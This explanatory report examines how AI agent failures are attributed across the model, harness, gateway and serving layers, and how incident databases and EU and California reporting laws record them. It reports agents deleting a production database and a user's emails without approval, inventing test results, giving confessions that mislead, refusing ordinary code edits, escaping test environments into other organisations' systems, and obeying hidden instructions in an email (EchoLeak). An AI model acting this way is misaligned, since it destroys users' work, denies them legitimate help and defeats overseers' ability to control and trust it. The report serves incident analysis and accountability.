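The question can also shape the answer. Dwyer's agent denied having written its own message, while Crane's accepted all the blame. Neither had access to the logs of the layers around it. A model can't report that a gateway deleted an instruction or that its harness gave a message the wrong role, because it receives only the result. When the bug in Claude Code cleared old reasoning from sessions, an agent that no longer had its reasons for an edit in context could only guess at them if a user asked.

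An agent's confession can mislead if the agent had lost the instruction it admits to breaking. In February 2026 an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox, and the user attributed this to the agent having lost an instruction. Suppose a user in that position asks, "Didn't I tell you to check with me first?" The question puts the instruction back into the context, so the agent can quote it, agree that it applied and apologise for breaking it, even if the instruction was missing when the deletions began. The request the harness sent just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

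Some parts of a confession are useful leads. Crane's agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before the deletion, and anyone with the session's log could check whether it had opened those pages. The agent also cited a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about git, a program that manages versions of code. An investigator could also check whether Cursor had given it any rule about deleting cloud storage.

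### How a wrong diagnosis costs time

A failure is harder to diagnose when the report goes to people who don't have the logs. Dwyer published screenshots, which don't show which role the harness gave each message, and readers were still arguing about which layer was at fault months after he first saw the problem. RYSH233 gave Cursor a request ID, and the staff separated two faults in their first reply. During the Claude Code decline, bcherny could read the transcripts of users who sent Anthropic their feedback IDs. Dwyer's choice to post publicly may have slowed the repair, but that is only an inference, and the publicity may have sped it up.

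Treating separate faults as one can end an investigation early. In one Cursor thread, some months after their first reply, the staff wrote that false messages about interruptions had become much less common and closed the thread. When the user wrote again, the staff said they were still tracking a second fault, in which the model's text looked like a user's message, and had no date for a fix. The second fault was more serious for safety because it could give the agent a decision that the user had never made. The staff had tracked the faults separately, but someone who saw only that the thread was closed would have thought both were gone.

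Blaming the user can also end an inquiry. The replies to Dwyer, the Reddit user and Crane show this reaction, but they don't show that it delayed the discovery of a failure. Dwyer wrote a second article anyway, and Crane's account drew wide coverage. People who accept the criticism, tighten their permissions and never file a report are the most likely to give up, and they don't appear in public records.

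Workarounds have a similar effect. yurukusa recommends going back to Opus 4.7, and Cursor's staff told users to stop the agent and start a new chat. Both are sensible for someone with work to finish. Suppose 200 people a week encounter invented test results and one in ten reports them. If 150 of the 200 switch models, reports fall from 20 a week to five, even though Opus 4.8 fails as often as before. This effect on reporting is an inference. A developer can avoid being misled by dividing the number of reports by the number of sessions that still use the affected version.

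Few of these cases have dates good enough to measure a delay:

| Case | From | To | Time | Did a wrong diagnosis cause the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False user messages | Dwyer's first sighting, 27 January | Safeguard in Claude Code, 3–19 July | 157–173 days | Unknown; Anthropic has not said when it found a cause |
| PocketOS | The deletion | Crane's public account | One day | No |
| Unauthorised access by a Claude model | January | August | Six to eight months | No; Anthropic's search missed the transcripts |

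The last row comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, including during cybersecurity evaluations. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, it found a set that the search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. This delay was longer than the one for false user messages, even though nobody had blamed the wrong layer, so a long delay by itself is poor evidence of misattribution.

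### When a harness fault looks like disobedience

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and read a harness fault as bad intent in the model. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete an old database and waits. A monitoring service then sends an automatic message that includes the word "proceed". The harness delivers it as if the owner had typed it, as Claude Code once did with webhooks, and the agent deletes the database. To the owner, who typed nothing, the agent appears to have asked for permission and gone ahead without it.

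If the developer concludes that the model is defiant and trains it to be more cautious, the model may reject real approvals, while the next webhook can still approve an action. An attacker who learned to send such messages could also get actions approved. False alarms may also make people slower to believe a report of real disobedience, though none of these cases shows that happening.

A milder version of the mistake can start in the client. In February 2026, timvisher-dd described a bug in software that connects Claude's agent kit to other programs. When a background command finished, the kit gave the model an extra turn. The software held the output of that turn until the user sent another message, then handled the old output first. A user who typed "yes" got a reply about the background command, and could easily have thought that Claude was ignoring them.

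In April 2026, many users complained that Opus 4.7 refused to edit ordinary code. Subagents in Claude Code would read a few files, then stop and report that a system instruction forbade them to change the code. One headline called the model an "overzealous query cop". rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* traced the refusals to three sentences that Claude Code adds whenever the model reads a file. A similar problem appeared in Bolt's coding product, where Opus 4.7 made odd remarks about whether code was "malicious" or "benign" and sometimes stopped work. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet.

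The two explanations name different layers, and a small experiment could compare them by running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the same files, with and without the three sentences. If Opus 4.7 refused either way, the cause would probably be in the model. If it refused only when the sentences were present, and Opus 4.6 never refused, the failure would come from the interaction between Opus 4.7 and the sentences. Opus 4.7 would then have seemed overzealous because it followed too literally an instruction that its user had never seen.

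## What incident registers and reporting laws record about the layer

A diagnosis helps other companies only if they can find it. Public databases collect accounts of harm involving AI so that people can learn from them, and some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to a government. Most of these records don't identify the layer at fault, because the people who write them rarely have the logs and the forms rarely have a place for them.

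### One deletion in two databases

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* covers the deletion of PocketOS's database and draws on three news articles. These are its main fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Alleged developers | Cursor, Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) and Anthropic |
| Alleged deployers | PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane |
| Harmed parties | PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses |
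| Implicated AI systems | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6, Railway's API and volumes, and two general categories |
| Type of risk | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Entity presented as the main cause | AI |
| Timing and intent | After deployment; unintentional |

The entry doesn't give the version of Cursor, the prompt, the logs or the company that served Claude to Cursor. A reader can't tell from it whether a later version of Cursor would have blocked the deletion.

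Software chose the labels in the last three rows. The label "AI" covers both the model and the harness, so even when it is correct, it does not show which of them failed. It also fits poorly with one of the entry's sources. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. A researcher who counted causes across the database would add this case to the AI total and miss the cloud provider's part in it.

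The database groups incidents as variants if they have the same causes, harms and AI system, but editors can't apply this rule when nobody has established the causes. The entry also lists similar incidents, which software selects by comparing the text. They include a security robot's fall into a fountain in 2017.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. AI wrote the summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The summary attributes the loss to the agent's misinterpretation of a routine task and doesn't mention Railway. The entry also lists real estate among the industries, presumably because the software misclassified car rental as property rental. Someone who read only this entry would conclude that the agent caused the whole failure.

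### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has also designed a form that countries could adopt for their own reporting systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 questions from 88 candidates and makes seven of them mandatory. These cover the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

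The name and version of the system are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the incident and the questions about whether it involved the model, the training data or an interaction between several AI systems. No question covers a harness, a gateway or a serving stack.

The mandatory question about the AI system's relation to the incident offers answers such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", which don't distinguish between the system's layers. In the invoice case, a user could tick "direct cause" whether the gateway had deleted the instruction or the model had ignored it.

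The OECD keeps the form short so that anyone can use it, and a member of the public may not know which version of a harness was running. Perset and colleagues suggest that countries could add guidelines for parties with privileged access, including questions about causes. Countries can also make more questions mandatory, and it would be sensible to require the harness version first in reports from companies.

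### What an investigator would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that could establish a cause. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a crew's mistake to supervision and company practice. They distinguish three kinds of cause, which the PocketOS deletion can illustrate:

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Example from PocketOS |
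|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness | Cursor relied on written rules to prevent destructive commands |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Railway's token had broad permissions |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment |

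"Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in what the agent does and doesn't imply a humanlike mind. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other two kinds of factor help produce them. An investigator is supposed to look for all three because different parties can fix them.

The scheme has no separate category for the serving stack or a gateway. When vLLM left out the marker that opened Kimi K2's turn, the model answered in text instead of calling tools. An investigator using these categories might wrongly record this as a system factor in the harness or a failure of understanding.

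The list of evidence is more useful for separating layers. Ezell and colleagues want a log of inputs and outputs for every component, including the harness's filters and parsers. They also ask for exact versions, sampling settings, a history of changes to the model and the harness, and each tool's permissions, errors and state. The incident report would include versions, settings and redacted logs. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. That would still leave a gap in the invoice case, because the gateway company was neither the developer nor the deployer.

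In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A developer would need to know which, because separating the user's instructions more clearly from other text would help with the first problem but not the second.

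Public databases lack evidence of which layer failed because they depend on news and voluntary submissions. Companies have much of this evidence but usually analyse it privately, with no outside check and little reason to publish an embarrassing result. Governments can require companies to hand it over, but someone still has to analyse it, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

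### What the law requires now

The most relevant reporting duties are two in the European Union's AI Act and one in California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models. In the AI Act, "provider" means roughly the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August |
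| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if the threat is imminent | In force since 1 January |

Article 55 covers the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The article doesn't mention a root cause. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more detailed. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, committed signatories to reconstruct the chain of events as far as possible and provide a root cause analysis that described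 the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. A deleted instruction would be such a factor, but a model developer that saw only the shortened prompt would have no reason to suspect a deletion.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. AI CERTs, a training company, lists the deadlines as two days for widespread infringements or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious outcomes.

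The European Commission originally expected the reporting duty in Article 73 to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives these dates for high-risk duties in general but doesn't mention Article 73, so it is unclear from its summary whether the reporting duty moved too.

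As adopted in 2024, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence, because a provider that replaces its harness on the day of an incident may never be able to reproduce the failure.

The company that has to report a failure may not have the evidence to tell which layer caused it. Suppose a firm adapts another company's general-purpose model to rank job applicants. Under draft EU guidelines that Paul, Weiss summarises, the firm may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. If a gateway deletes the instruction to ignore applicants' ages before it reaches the model, the firm's log will still contain both the instruction and the discriminatory ranking, so the firm could honestly but mistakenly report that the model failed.

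SB 53 requires less detail about causes, and a report does not have to identify a root cause. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

A developer may have to attribute a failure before it knows whether to report it. Some incidents are reportable only because a "catastrophic risk" has caused harm, and the California Legislature sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes an exclusion for harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute". A developer that attributes the failure to the harness may conclude that it has nothing to report, and it has an interest in reaching that conclusion. The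 15-day deadline may also be too short for a failure that involves several companies, since Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm one bug in its own harness.

None of these three duties gives a deployer access to the model developer's logs, or gives the developer access to the deployer's. Under each duty, information goes to an authority, which would have to question both companies to combine what they know. The EU has some means to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, rules in force since 10 August 2026 govern how the Commission gets access to a model and appoints independent experts.

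In California, the public can't get individual reports through records requests, and even the copies for legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly report by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### Does the AI Act cover a developer's own tests?

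In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, and that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal proceedings could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

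Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. The argument that it doesn't is based on the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. A company that has never supplied a model to anyone therefore arguably has no duty to report what that model did.

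*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply to unreleased models too. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, gives this view some support. It exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

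The Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's escape to another company's servers hardly fits that definition, so this exclusion does not settle whether the exemption applies.

The exemption is strongest for a model that no customer has used and weaker when a released model took part. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as giving an internal research model "the broadest confirmed role". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the duty to report depends on which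 model took part, regulators will have to rely on the developer to identify it, because at first no one else can.

### One flaw, many deployers

A person can also report a flaw before it causes harm, but it is hard to decide whom to tell when many products use the same model. If a researcher finds that a model treats text in a tool's output as the user's approval and tells only the maker of one harness, that company can add a check, but every other product built on the model keeps the flaw. The model's developer can fix it for everyone, though perhaps only in the next model, and deployers need a warning in the meantime. If the model's weights are open, the developer may not know who the deployers are.

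The responses to false user messages in 2026 followed this pattern. Cursor worked on its own software and Anthropic changed the notifications in Claude Code, but neither change would protect people using Claude in another harness.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a system for passing flaw reports to everyone affected, partly because the same attack often works on several companies' models. It also proposes a standard report form, wider disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Telling more companies about a flaw makes it more likely to leak before anyone has a fix. Retraining a model can take much longer than patching a program, so companies would also have to keep flaws secret for longer than software companies are used to.

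Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, but their rules can lead people to send a report to the wrong team. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, the rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a verifiable security effect on one of the company's services. Other complaints about the model's behaviour went to a feedback form. A false approval is a security flaw if the harness gave a stranger's text the user role, but it looks like a behaviour problem if the model invented the text. The reporter has to guess which layer failed before anyone with access to the logs has checked them. A single intake desk could avoid this by accepting both kinds of report and assigning them after an investigation.

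### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

The 50-call session in the earlier example used 2.55 million tokens of input, which would take up roughly 10 megabytes at about four bytes per token. A company with a million such sessions a day would need about 300 terabytes to keep 30 days of input. But only 100,000 of each session's tokens are new, so storing each message once, with a record of anything the harness later removed or changed, would take about one twenty-fifth of the space.

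Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, since a full investigation may need the harness's code or access to the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted interface. This protects the secrets, but outsiders have to trust a conclusion they can't check. Regulators may also lack the expertise to use such access well. Companies have another reason to be vague, since it is unclear how much a detailed report would expose them to lawsuits.

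Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping everything, particularly because an agent's log can contain messages from people who never agreed to use the product. Ezell and colleagues recommend a short default storage period, with longer storage for agents that can do more damage, such as those that make purchases. They also favour strict limits on who qualifies for zero data retention. These limits would help investigators, but some of the customers with the best reasons to want no data stored, such as hospitals, are also the ones whose incidents matter most.

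These objections apply much less to a short list of identifiers. A mandatory report could give the versions of the model and harness, the company that served the model and the request IDs of the calls involved. None of these contains a user's text, and they cost almost nothing to store. They would let an authority ask the right companies for the right records, if the records still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if a report was filed two months after the event, the records for its request IDs might already have been deleted.
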